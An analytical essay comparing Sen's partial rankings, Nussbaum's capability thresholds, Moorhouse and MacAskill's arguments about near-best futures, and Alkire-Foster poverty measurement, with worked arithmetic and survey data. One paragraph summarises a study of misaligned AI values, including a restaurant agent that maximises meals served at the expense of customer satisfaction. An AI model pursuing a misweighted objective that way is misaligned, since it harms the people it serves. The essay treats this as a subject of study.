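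To see how the range of weights matters, suppose policy A scores 8 for health and 4 for education, and policy B scores 5 and 6. If health has weight w and education has weight 1 − w, A's total is 8w + 4(1 − w), or 4 + 4w, and B's is 5w + 6(1 − w), or 6 − w. A therefore has the higher total whenever w is above 0.4.

| Weight on health | A's total | B's total | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.7 | B |
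| 0.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 | A |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 5.2 | A |

If reasonable people put the weight on health anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, they all prefer A and don't need to agree on an exact figure. If some would go as low as 0.3, the pair is undecided. Checking the two ends of the range is enough, because the gap between the totals changes at a constant rate as the weight changes.

With a single set of weights, the method ranks every pair. If any weights are acceptable, even ones that put everything on a single capability, it amounts to what Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, calls the "dominance partial ordering". One option then ranks above another only if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else. Sen didn't think dominance would be enough for all the comparisons people want to make, and said they would also have to reason about relative importance.

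Dominance also assumes that more of each listed item is better. Sen noted that the method has difficulty with things that are good in some cases and bad in others, although he expected most of these to be only means to something else. Nussbaum's examples of unjust freedoms show why the people making the list have to describe its items carefully before anyone ranks anything.

### What each added dimension does

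A longer list makes dominance much rarer. Suppose that two options have scores drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties are negligible and each option has an even chance of leading on any dimension. The probability that the first leads on all n dimensions is (1/2)ⁿ, and the same is true of the second. The probability that one of them dominates the other is therefore

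2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

If the dimensions are independent, dominance would rank 50% of pairs with two dimensions, 25% with three, and about 0.2%, or one pair in 500, with ten. Real scores are seldom independent, since countries with good schools tend to have good hospitals too, so dominance would usually rank more pairs than this.

Narrowing the range of weights helps a great deal. Suppose one country leads another by 2 points on nine dimensions and trails it by 1 point on the tenth, so neither dominates. The second country ranks higher only if the tenth dimension has more than two-thirds of the total weight, which most people would find hard to defend when there are nine others. If we exclude weights that extreme, the first country ranks higher.

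The method also ranks far more pairs in general than dominance does. Suppose the scores on all ten dimensions are independent and follow the same normal distribution, and each weight can be anything from 0.05 to 0.15, where equal weights would be 0.1. The method then ranks about a quarter of all pairs, compared with 0.2% under dominance. It still leaves most pairs undecided, even though no capability can count for more than three times as much as another.

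### Why undecided doesn't mean unacceptable

Adding a capability to the list can leave more pairs undecided under Sen's method and make more countries fail under a threshold rule. Suppose that country F scores 8 for health and 7 for education, and country G scores 6 for each. F dominates G, and both clear a threshold of 5. If we add political control, where F scores 4 and G scores 6, F no longer dominates G, so the pair is undecided, and F fails the threshold rule.

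We learn the same thing about F from the extra dimension in both cases, but F is unacceptable only under the threshold rule. In general, under dominance, adding a dimension can leave a previously ranked pair undecided, but it can't reverse the ranking. Adding a threshold can change a result only from pass to fail.

The difference is clearer with more options. The next table is for ten options with independent scores, where each option has a 50% chance of clearing each threshold. It gives the average number of options that no other option dominates and the average number that clear every threshold.

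| Dimensions | Options that no other dominates | Options that clear every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

With ten dimensions, almost every option is unbeaten and almost none passes every threshold. The worry that longer lists make good futures rare depends on the last column, so it doesn't arise from Sen's method. Sen doesn't apply the method to whole futures. If someone did, a longer list would leave more futures unranked, but that wouldn't show that fewer of them are good.

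They also couldn't conclude that many are good. An unbeaten option may still be dreadful if all the alternatives are dreadful too, and Sen's method provides no way to express this. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) uses "partitionism" for theories that divide social structures into just and unjust ones, as Nussbaum's does. A "bare" partitionism draws only that line, while a "rich" one also compares structures on the same side of it. Nussbaum's threshold rule alone is bare, though adding a measure of shortfalls would make it richer. Sen compares structures but draws no line, so he can't say when a society has done enough.

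### Whether such rankings settle enough

In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) answers the objection that governments have to make decisions and so have little use for a method that leaves most pairs undecided. He distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every other, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any other. When x and y can't be ranked, neither is optimal, but both are maximal if no other option is better than either. He thinks it is reasonable to choose either, but not an option that is clearly worse.

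Sen gives the example of Ashraf, who can stop one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen thinks Ashraf could reason as carefully as possible and still be unable to rank the two outcomes, or even to call them equally bad. Ashraf can still see that either would be better than the destruction of all of Iraq. The logical point doesn't depend on this example, in which many people will think that saving the thousand lives is plainly right. Nor does it depend on incommensurability, since people often rank things that have no common unit.

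Some pairs will stay undecided however long people think about them, which Sen calls "assertive" incompleteness. He calls incompleteness "tentative" when more information or discussion could resolve it. For example, if the people comparing policies A and B came to agree that health deserved at least half the weight, they could rank A higher. When a decision can't wait, Sen advises choosing a maximal option. He points to Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't work out which of two haystacks was better, though either was better than starving.

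Choosing freely among maximal options can leave a government worse off when it makes several decisions in sequence. Suppose the weight on health can range from 0.3 to 0.8, so that A and B are undecided, and a new policy C scores 7 for health and 3 for education. C is worse than A on both dimensions, but it beats B whenever the weight on health is above 0.6, so B and C are undecided too. A government could move from A to B and later from B to C without ever choosing the lower-ranked option of a pair, yet end up with a policy that is worse than A under every set of weights. To avoid this, it would have to compare each new proposal with the policies it had given up as well as with the current one.

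Sen's broader reply is that most urgent questions of justice don't need a complete ranking. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he observes that the Parisians who stormed the Bastille, and later Gandhi and King, were trying to remove clear injustices, not build a perfectly just world. His 2016 lecture adds the case of slavery. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both wanted to abolish it, though Smith would probably have given markets a larger role in the society that followed. They could agree that ending slavery would be an improvement without agreeing on an ideal society.

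Sen's argument is persuasive about slavery and famine, where almost any reasonable weights give the same answer. It is less helpful to a finance minister choosing between a hospital and a school, where the answer depends on the weights. Sen accepts that reasoning alone can't always pick one maximal option. A threshold list doesn't necessarily do better here, since either choice may leave someone below a threshold.

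Sen goes further and claims that theories of perfect justice are redundant. The academic blog post *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (Crooked Timber, 2010) rejects that claim but agrees with him that theorists should spend more time on how to make societies less unjust. One argument against redundancy is that comparing two imperfect societies requires principles that would also identify a perfect one. That follows only if the principles can rank every pair. With a weight on health from 0.3 to 0.8, the principles rank A above C but can't choose between A and B, so they support a definite improvement without identifying a best policy.

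## The argument that more thresholds leave fewer acceptable futures

In the earlier example with ten dimensions, almost no option cleared every threshold. Nussbaum doesn't judge whole futures by a capability list, but someone who did could use the same arithmetic to argue that acceptable futures are rare.

1. An acceptable future clears every threshold.
2. There are many thresholds.
3. A future can fail any of them.
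4. The failures are largely independent, so a future that clears some thresholds is hardly more likely to clear the others.
5. So only a small share of likely futures are acceptable.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on what share of futures miss each threshold, and the premises don't include those numbers. A future "can fail" a threshold whether half of all futures miss it or only one in a million does.

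### What logic settles and what it leaves open

Adding a threshold can't make more futures acceptable, because any future that clears eleven thresholds also clears the first ten. For the same reason, adding a condition can't make an event more probable. In an example from The Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy*, Kamala Harris could not have been more likely to become president through Joe Biden's removal from office than to become president at all.

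How much a new threshold shrinks the set of acceptable futures depends on how many futures meet all the existing thresholds but fail the new one. That is an empirical question, and the number could be zero. For example, if a list already requires everyone to finish secondary school, adding a literacy threshold will exclude almost no futures.

If every threshold has the same pass rate p and the failures are independent, the joint pass rate for n thresholds is pⁿ.

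| Pass rate for each threshold | 5 thresholds | 10 thresholds | 20 thresholds | 50 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Ten thresholds exclude about two-thirds of futures when each has a pass rate of 0.9, but only about a tenth when each has a pass rate of 0.99. So a long list alone doesn't show that acceptable futures are rare.

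The length of the list matters even less if we read Nussbaum's standard literally, as requiring every person to reach every threshold. Suppose a future contains five million people, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of falling below the threshold for health. The chance that nobody falls below it is 0.999999^5,000,000, or about 0.7%, so almost every such future fails on health alone. The pass rates from here on use the softer reading, under which a future passes if its institutions guarantee the minimum.

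### Value as a product of factors

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make a related argument about how good the future will be, rather than how just. They ask how many likely futures would achieve most of what humanity could achieve if it survives. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

- A *best feasible* future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.
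- A *near-best* future, or "eutopia", has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one.
- A *mostly-great* future has at least 50% of that value.

They measure value using gambles. Extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that one mistake could deprive the future of most of its value, even if everyone alive were content. For example, people might own digital minds as they now own software, and treat them much worse than they should. But if people gave digital minds the vote, those minds could soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster on any view that gives special importance to human values. They describe similar problems about population size, the nature of wellbeing and the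 ownership of other star systems, and conclude that there is often no safe option that every reasonable moral view would accept.

They use a toy model to show how one flaw can do so much damage. In the model, the value of the future is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single factor near 0 makes the product low. For example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

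The average value of each factor is 1/2, so the average value of the future is (1/2)ᴺ. With five factors, that is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future at the median scores 0.009, one at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this model, although elsewhere they define it as the 99.99th, which scores 0.64 here. A mostly-great future needs half the best feasible score, which is 0.24 using the 99.9th percentile and 0.32 using the 99.99th. About 1.6% of futures reach 0.24 and 0.6% reach 0.32. The inconsistency is small, but these percentages fall on either side of the 1% they suggest as a rough limit for calling mostly-great futures very unlikely.

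The model says much less about thresholds than it may seem to. The next table applies four rules to the same five factors.

| Rule | Share of futures that pass |
|---|---|
| Every factor is above 0.1 | 59% |
| The average is above 0.5 | 50% |
| Every factor is above 0.5 | 3% |
| The product is above 0.5 | 0.08% |

A future needs a high score on every factor to pass the product rule, since even five scores of 0.87 multiply to slightly less than 0.5. Every future that passes also clears a threshold of 0.1 on each of the five factors, but very few futures that clear those thresholds pass the product rule. For example, a future that scores 0.2 on every factor clears all five thresholds, but its product is 0.0003. So someone could accept the whole model, conclude that mostly-great futures are extremely rare, and still think that most futures clear every threshold.

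### Fussy and easygoing views

The product is only one way to value the future, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare moral views more generally. They call a view *easygoing* if many likely futures come close in value to the best feasible one, and *fussy* if few do. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. In this utopia, war is over, the Earth's environment has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

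In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse say their intuitions strongly favour having this utopia for certain over a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They argue that these intuitions are mistaken, because most plausible moral views are fussy.

The argument starts with views on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the usual example. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. To come close to the best possible future, a civilisation would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, since the best uses are probably much better than nearly all the others.

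Other views put an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity can probably make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, value rises almost in a straight line, so the view behaves like one with no limit. An easygoing view therefore has to limit the value of the difference that humanity makes, and set that limit fairly low.

Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let f be a function that starts at 0 and rises towards a limit of 1, g the quantity of goods and b the quantity of bads. A view can value the two separately,

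v = f(g) − f(b),

or subtract one from the other first,

v = f(g − b).

Suppose that one star system's worth of goods is enough for a mostly-great future, so that f(1) = 0.5. If we value goods and bads separately, a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars within reach but lets one star system's worth of its resources go to bad things has a value of at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If we instead subtract bads from goods before applying f, the loss is negligible and the view is easygoing.

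Moorhouse and MacAskill think that subtracting first leads to absurd results. A future with a million galaxies of bads, and just enough goods elsewhere to balance them, would be equal in value to extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. In a comment on the forum summary, OscarD suggested avoiding this by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off. MacAskill agreed that this would work and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar view, but he thought it had other problems, including that it would probably make near-term extinction look attractive.

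The upper limit on goods resembles Nussbaum's threshold, because once f(g) is close to 1, more goods add almost nothing and can't make up for bads.

A standard that requires everything on a list can still be easygoing rather than fussy if its thresholds are lenient. If a view gives a value of 1 to every future that clears all the thresholds and 0 to every other future, the share of near-best futures equals the joint pass rate, which is 59% with five independent factors and thresholds at 0.1. This would be a strange view of value, since it treats a barely acceptable future as no worse than the best one.

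### A minimum of justice and a near-best future

The common-sense utopia would probably meet most or all of Nussbaum's thresholds, at least if its citizens had a say in how it was governed. On a view where value is proportional to resources, it would still have almost none of the value of a best feasible future. These judgments are compatible because Nussbaum's list is about the minimum a society owes its members, while *No Easy Eutopia* is about how close the future comes to the best that humanity could achieve. Evidence that near-best futures are rare is therefore not evidence that minimally just futures are rare.

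A future that achieves only a small fraction of the best feasible value could still be far better than the present. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, Moorhouse warned readers against thinking of a future with a hundred-thousandth of that value as barren. He thinks our own world, even without its harm and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible.

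The fractions depend on Moorhouse and MacAskill's decision to consider only moral views that can rank any two prospects, including gambles. Sen would reject this assumption, and they acknowledge that it is substantive and that further work should examine it. If some pairs of futures have no ranking, there may be no fact about whether a given future has 50% of the value of the best one. Someone who uses Sen's intersection approach could still rank some futures above others.

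A version of Arneson's objection also applies to the premise that an acceptable future must meet every threshold, since a future that failed one might still be very good overall.

### How much independence matters

Without independence, the pass rates for single thresholds tell us surprisingly little about the joint pass rate. If the separate rates are p(1), …, p(n), the joint rate can be anywhere between

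max(0, p(1) + … + p(n) − (n − 1))

and the smallest of the p's. The upper limit holds because futures can't clear all the thresholds more often than they clear the hardest one. They reach the lower limit when no future fails more than one threshold, so that the failures add up without overlapping.

If each of ten thresholds has a pass rate of 90%, the share of futures that pass all ten could be anywhere from zero to 90%. It is 90% if the same futures fail every threshold, and zero if a different 10% fail each one. The separate pass rates therefore don't establish whether most futures are acceptable or none are. If each pass rate is 99%, however, between 90% and 99% of futures pass all ten, so most are acceptable regardless of how the failures overlap.

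Between these limits, a simple model shows how much a common cause can help. Suppose each future has some general strength M, such as the quality of its institutions, and a separate element of luck E(j) for each threshold j. M and all the E's are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The future's score on threshold j is

Z(j) = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E(j),

where ρ is the correlation between any two scores. A future clears a threshold if its score is above −1.28, which happens 90% of the time whatever the value of ρ.

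| Correlation between scores | Joint pass rate for ten thresholds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 74% |
| 1 | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a future of average strength has a 96.5% chance of clearing any one threshold and a 70% chance of clearing all ten. The chance of clearing all ten falls to about 10% for a future one standard deviation below average in strength and rises to 98% for a future one standard deviation above. Failures tend to occur together in the same weak futures, so more of the other futures have none.

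When thresholds are correlated, the joint pass rate still falls as the list grows, but much more slowly than when they are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty thresholds have a joint pass rate of about 35%, the same as ten independent ones.

Nobody knows how strongly meeting one threshold correlates with meeting the others across possible futures. Shortfalls among people alive today tend to occur together, according to household surveys, but that is weak evidence about societies run with advanced AI. Meeting some thresholds may also make others harder to meet, in which case the share of futures that meet all of them would be lower than independence implies. The independence premise could therefore be wrong in either direction, though positive correlation seems more likely because good government, wealth and peace help with so many capabilities at once.

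The product model is even more sensitive to correlation. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill calculates that if all five factors are perfectly correlated, the average value of the future rises from 1/32 to 1/6, even though no single factor improves on average. The share of futures with a product above 0.5 rises from 0.08% to about 13%.

### Counting the thresholds

The premise that there are many thresholds depends on how we divide up Nussbaum's headings. If we listed good health, food and shelter as three thresholds instead of one, the same futures would meet them.

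Splitting a heading into parts doesn't change which futures are acceptable, but the formula pⁿ can make them seem rarer. If each of the ten headings has a pass rate of 0.9, the formula gives a joint rate of 35%. If an analyst splits every heading into three parts and gives each part a pass rate of 0.9, the joint rate falls to 4%. The mistake is giving each part the pass rate of the whole heading. For three parts to have a joint pass rate of 0.9, each must have a rate of about 0.965 among the futures that clear the parts before it, if their rates are equal.

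Forecasters face the same problem. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes how someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into stages, giving each stage a probability and multiplying them. Its example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination for president in 2016. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump's chance of passing all six would be 1.6%, but he won. A related discussion, *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, explains that the chance of passing a later stage should be conditional on having passed the earlier ones. If Trump had already passed four, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and his chances at each of the last two were probably better than even.

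Small errors also compound. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly underestimating the probability of each of many stages can make the final figure much too low. If the true pass rate for each threshold is 0.95 and we guess 0.9, our estimate of the joint rate is 35% instead of 60% for ten independent thresholds, and 4% instead of 21% for thirty.

None of this makes multiplication wrong. For any three thresholds A, B and C, it is always true that

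P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The error is to use P(B) and P(C) where the formula needs conditional probabilities. Someone who estimates the conditional probabilities carefully should get the same answer however they split the list.

This protection doesn't apply to the product model, where splitting a factor can change the value of the future itself. If we replace one of the five factors with two, and again let each be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value falls from 1/32 to 1/64. A critical review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, suggests that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the model above, 66 factors would be enough to bring the average that low.

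Anyone who draws a conclusion from the number of factors therefore has to explain why there are five, or sixty-six, and show that a score near zero on any one of them would ruin everything else. That is plausible for some factors, such as whether the inhabitants of the future are conscious, but much less plausible for play or contact with nature. Fleurbaey had similar doubts about illiteracy.

### Deliberate effort

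Even if few possible futures are acceptable, people may still be able to reach one by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, uses the example of flight. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

This matters because the odds in *No Easy Eutopia* deliberately exclude such efforts. To decide whether a view is fussy, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how likely mostly-great futures would be if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes, whatever those turned out to be. They are more optimistic when they take deliberate effort into account. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on a range of 5–10%.

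Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger who works for Forethought, puts the odds of a near-best future at about one in ten. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that reaching such a future requires the right answer to every important moral question. Advanced AI might supply those answers, but people might not ask for them or might ignore them. This argument also requires many things to go right together, so it raises the same question about whether they are independent. A society that listened to good moral advice on one question would probably listen to it on others.

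Most efforts to meet capability thresholds don't aim at the best possible future. A government can provide school meals or protect the right to vote without having any view about what that future would be. The default odds of meeting a threshold already include the effects of such efforts, so they could be high even if hardly anyone were trying to bring about the best outcome. Whether they are high depends on what governments do.

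When someone does aim at a target, they can be less accurate if it is larger. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies a powerful AI system whose values differ slightly from human values. In its simplest model, the world has N possible states, and the system pushes it towards whichever state the system values most. Suppose people rate k of the states as perfect and use at least three different ratings overall. The system can then lead to the worst state only if its values differ from human values on at least k + 1 states. With 100 states, a difference on one state can be enough if none is rated perfect, but differences on at least 31 are needed if 30 are rated perfect.

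Cross and colleagues prove that such failures are possible but don't estimate how likely they are. Applying the result to capability lists is a further step. If people regarded every future that cleared their thresholds as perfect, lower thresholds would make more futures perfect and allow for more errors in the AI system's values.

A complete list of values isn't enough by itself. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant's AI agent that cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives the two the wrong relative weight, it might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. Setting a minimum for each would prevent this.

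### Whether fixing one factor helps

Carl Shulman objected in an August 2025 comment on the forum summary that if value is as fragile as the product model suggests, there may be little point in fixing any one thing. People would still get many other factors wrong, he argued, so the future would still be an extreme failure compared with the best one. He thought there was much more to gain in worlds where value is less fragile, for instance because better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth lead people to get most things right. In those worlds, preventing a catastrophe that would disrupt this process could save nearly all of the future's value.

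MacAskill replied that Shulman's point holds for a hundred factors but not necessarily for five. He also suggested working on cases where society has got all but one of the factors right, or improving all the factors together.

Setting one factor permanently to 1 doubles the average value of the future, however many factors there are. With five factors, the average rises from 1/32 to 1/16, which is a substantial gain. With a hundred, it rises from about 8 × 10⁻³¹ to about 16 × 10⁻³¹, which is still practically zero.

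Spreading an improvement across several factors helps only a little more than concentrating it in one. Raising the average of one factor from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the expected product of five independent factors by 20%, while raising all five averages to 0.52 increases it by 22%. But if the five factors were perfectly correlated, with averages still at 0.5, their expected product would be more than five times as high. With a hundred factors, perfect correlation would raise it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1/101. MacAskill's reply therefore depends mostly on correlation between the factors, which brings him close to Shulman's position, since better reasoning and bargaining could improve many factors together.

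Letting one person decide everything is a less appealing way to produce correlation. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill notes that, under the model, a single decision-maker can be the better option even if that person would do somewhat worse on each factor, because getting everything right is worth so much. He says this argument needs careful handling, given the terrible record of centralised power.

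The product model also understates the danger of correlated factors. The chance that all five factors fall below 0.1 is one in 100,000 if they are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. These extra failures hardly affect the model's average, because a future with five terrible scores is worth about 0 and no future can be worth less. The critical review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this lower limit a major mistake, since a future could easily be worse than nothing if, for example, it spread suffering wildlife across the universe or gave digital minds no moral consideration. Letting the factors go below zero wouldn't fix the model, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. If the worst futures are much worse than extinction, a gamble with correlated factors could be a bad bet, even though correlation makes a future more likely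 to clear every threshold.

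## Counting who falls short: union, intersection and dual-cutoff rules

Economists who measure poverty set a minimum in each of several areas of life, find out who falls below each one, and decide how many shortfalls make a person poor. Nobody can survey possible futures, but these economists can survey people and see how often those who meet some minimums also meet the others. Their data provide a test of the independence assumption, and one of their rules is an alternative to requiring every minimum to be met.

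### Three rules

A person is deprived in a dimension if she falls below its threshold. In *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster (2009) compare three rules for deciding whether a person is poor based on her deprivations. The union rule counts her as poor if she is deprived in at least one dimension, and the intersection rule does so only if she is deprived in all of them. Their own dual-cutoff rule uses one cutoff within each dimension and a second, k, for the minimum number of deprivations that makes a person poor. The table shows what each rule means with ten equally weighted dimensions.

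| Rule | She is poor if she has | She is not poor if she clears |
|---|---|---|
| Union | At least one deprivation | All ten thresholds |
| Dual cutoff with k = 3 | At least three deprivations | At least eight thresholds |
| Intersection | All ten deprivations | At least one threshold |

The union rule makes it hard to count as non-poor, because a person must meet every threshold, as Nussbaum requires for each citizen. The intersection rule sets the weakest possible standard for escaping poverty, since meeting one threshold is enough. Someone who is healthy but falls short in everything else would not be poor. *Counting Approaches* reports that researchers have rarely used the intersection rule.

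Adding a dimension to the list can therefore only increase the number of poor people under the union rule, and can only reduce it under the intersection rule.

### The Alkire-Foster method

Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, explain the dual-cutoff method with an imaginary society of four people.

| Person | Income (minimum 500) | Years of schooling (minimum 5) | Well nourished? | Improved sanitation? | Deprivation score |
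|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 14 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 13 | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 3 | No | No | 1 |
| 4 | 800 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.25 |

The method works as follows.

1. Choose the dimensions and set a deprivation cutoff in each.
2. For each person i and dimension j, let g(i,j) be 1 if the person is below the cutoff and 0 otherwise.
3. Give each dimension a weight w(j), so that the weights add up to 1. Here each weight is 0.25.
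4. Add up the weights of each person's deprivations to get her score, c(i) = w(1)g(i,1) + … + w(n)g(i,n).
5. Choose a poverty cutoff k, and count person i as poor if c(i) ≥ k.
6. Find the headcount H, which is the share of the population that is poor.
7. Find the intensity A, which is the average score of the poor.
8. Multiply them to get the index, H × A.

With k = 0.5, persons 2 and 3 are poor. H is 2/4 = 0.5, A is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, and the index is 0.375. Person 4's lack of schooling isn't counted because she isn't poor. Lowering k to 0.25 gives the union rule and makes three people poor, while raising it to 1 gives the intersection rule and leaves only person 3 poor.

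The index includes intensity because the headcount doesn't change when a poor person gets poorer. If person 2 became malnourished, H would stay at 0.5, but A would rise to 0.875 and the index to about 0.44.

The method keeps Nussbaum's demand that a surplus not make up for a shortfall, but drops her demand that every threshold be met. If person 4's income rose from 800 to 8,000, her score would still be 0.25. But she isn't counted as poor, because she clears three of the four thresholds. Someone can therefore accept all of Nussbaum's arguments against trading surpluses for shortfalls and still deny that a single shortfall is decisive.

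### A test on 5.2 billion people

Alkire and Robles (2016), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, applied the three rules to household surveys from 101 developing countries, using the ten indicators of the global Multidimensional Poverty Index. The UNDP and an Oxford research centre launched the index in 2010. The countries had a combined population of 5.2 billion at the time of the study. Everyone in a household was classified the same way.

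| Indicator | Weight | People with the deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| No one has five years of schooling | 1/6 | 13.6% |
| A school-aged child is not attending | 1/6 | 14.5% |
| A child died in the past five years | 1/6 | 16.9% |
| Someone is undernourished | 1/6 | 26.8% |
| No electricity | 1/18 | 21.8% |
| Inadequate or shared sanitation | 1/18 | 40.2% |
| No safe water nearby | 1/18 | 25.1% |
| Floor of dirt, sand or dung | 1/18 | 26.5% |
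| Cooks with wood, charcoal or dung | 1/18 | 53.0% |
| Few household assets | 1/18 | 23.4% |

(The paper also prints 13.6% for school attendance, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

About 3.9 billion people, or 75%, had at least one deprivation and so were poor under the union rule. With k at one third, the global index's cutoff, 30% were poor. Only 16.1 million people had every deprivation. The paper gives this as 3.1% of the population, but 16.1 million out of 5.2 billion is 0.3%.

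Alkire and Robles don't compare these results with what independence would predict, but their figures are enough to do it. Multiplying the ten pass rates gives

0.864 × 0.855 × 0.831 × 0.732 × 0.782 × 0.598 × 0.749 × 0.735 × 0.470 × 0.766 ≈ 0.04.

Twenty-five percent of people cleared all ten thresholds, compared with the roughly 4% who would have if the deprivations were independent. At most 47% could have done so, because everyone else lacked clean cooking fuel. Worldwide, 16.1 million people had all ten deprivations, compared with about 3,400 if the deprivations were independent.

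With only two indicators, the error from assuming independence is much less than sixfold, but it varies from pair to pair. Multiplying the pass rates for the two education indicators predicts that 73.9% of people would clear both, and 76.9% did. For sanitation and cooking fuel, it predicts 28%, but about 40% cleared both.

In the previous section's model of general strength and luck, a correlation of about 0.5 between the scores would produce the observed 25%. The fit is rough, because with the same correlation about 1% of people would have every deprivation, rather than 0.3%.

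Missing data make the 25% too high, because anyone whose only deprivation was in a missing indicator would appear to have none. Only 86 of the 101 countries had all ten indicators, and China, with about a quarter of the people, had no data on flooring. But this can't explain most of the gap, because leaving flooring out of the multiplication raises the prediction only to about 6%.

A more serious limitation is that the data pool very different countries. In Ukraine 11% of people had at least one deprivation, while in 14 countries at least 99.5% did. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect differences between countries rather than between people in the same country. Possible futures may differ in a similar way, with some much better governed than others, but the surveys don't measure by how much. The surveys show that assuming independence can be badly wrong for a list of basic needs,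 but they don't provide a correlation to use for futures.

Even in Barbados, 6.6% of people had at least one deprivation, so on a literal reading of Nussbaum's standard, Barbados fails, as Niger does. Although a quarter of people cleared every threshold, it doesn't follow that a quarter of countries did.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026), which uses the one-third cutoff, covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.2 billion, or 18.9%, are poor. The accompanying press release, UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026), reports a like-for-like increase of 51.5 million people since the previous update, including 15.8 million from new population estimates for countries without new surveys. The 18.9% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30%, since the countries differ and the schooling requirement is now six years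 rather than five. Many of the other 81% will still have one or two deprivations, so they don't clear every threshold.

### Why poverty researchers forgive a single deprivation

The main practical argument against the union rule is that it can classify nearly everyone as poor. In 46 of the 101 countries, at least 90% of people had some deprivation, so the rule would be little use to a government that wants to help the poorest first.

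The results also depend heavily on which indicators are on the list. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, 63% of people were deprived in cooking fuel and nothing else, and the union rule counts them all as poor. Many of them cooked with wood but had chimneys, which the survey didn't ask about. *Multidimensional Poverty and its Discontents* (Alkire 2011) reported a union rate of 58% for the 2010 version of the index, compared with the later 75%. The rate at the one-third cutoff went from 32% to 30%. The countries and surveys changed in between, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the suspicion that the union rule is less stable than the one-third cutoff.

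Data errors add to the problem. Alkire and Robles mention parents who misremember a child's date of birth, which can make the child look underweight, and an actor who stays thin for a role. Suppose that each of ten indicators wrongly records a deprivation for 1% of people who have none, and that the errors are independent. The union rule would then classify 9.6% of those people as poor. A rule requiring two deprivations would misclassify only 0.4%.

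These are good reasons for a statistics office to use a second cutoff, but they concern measurement and budgets. If the data were perfect, the argument from error would disappear, and a person with one deprivation would still lack something. Alkire and Robles allow that the union rule may suit a measure of human rights if every dimension is a right, everyone would avoid the deprivations if they could, and the measurements are accurate. Alkire and Foster call the rule intuitive when reaching the minimum in every dimension is essential for avoiding poverty.

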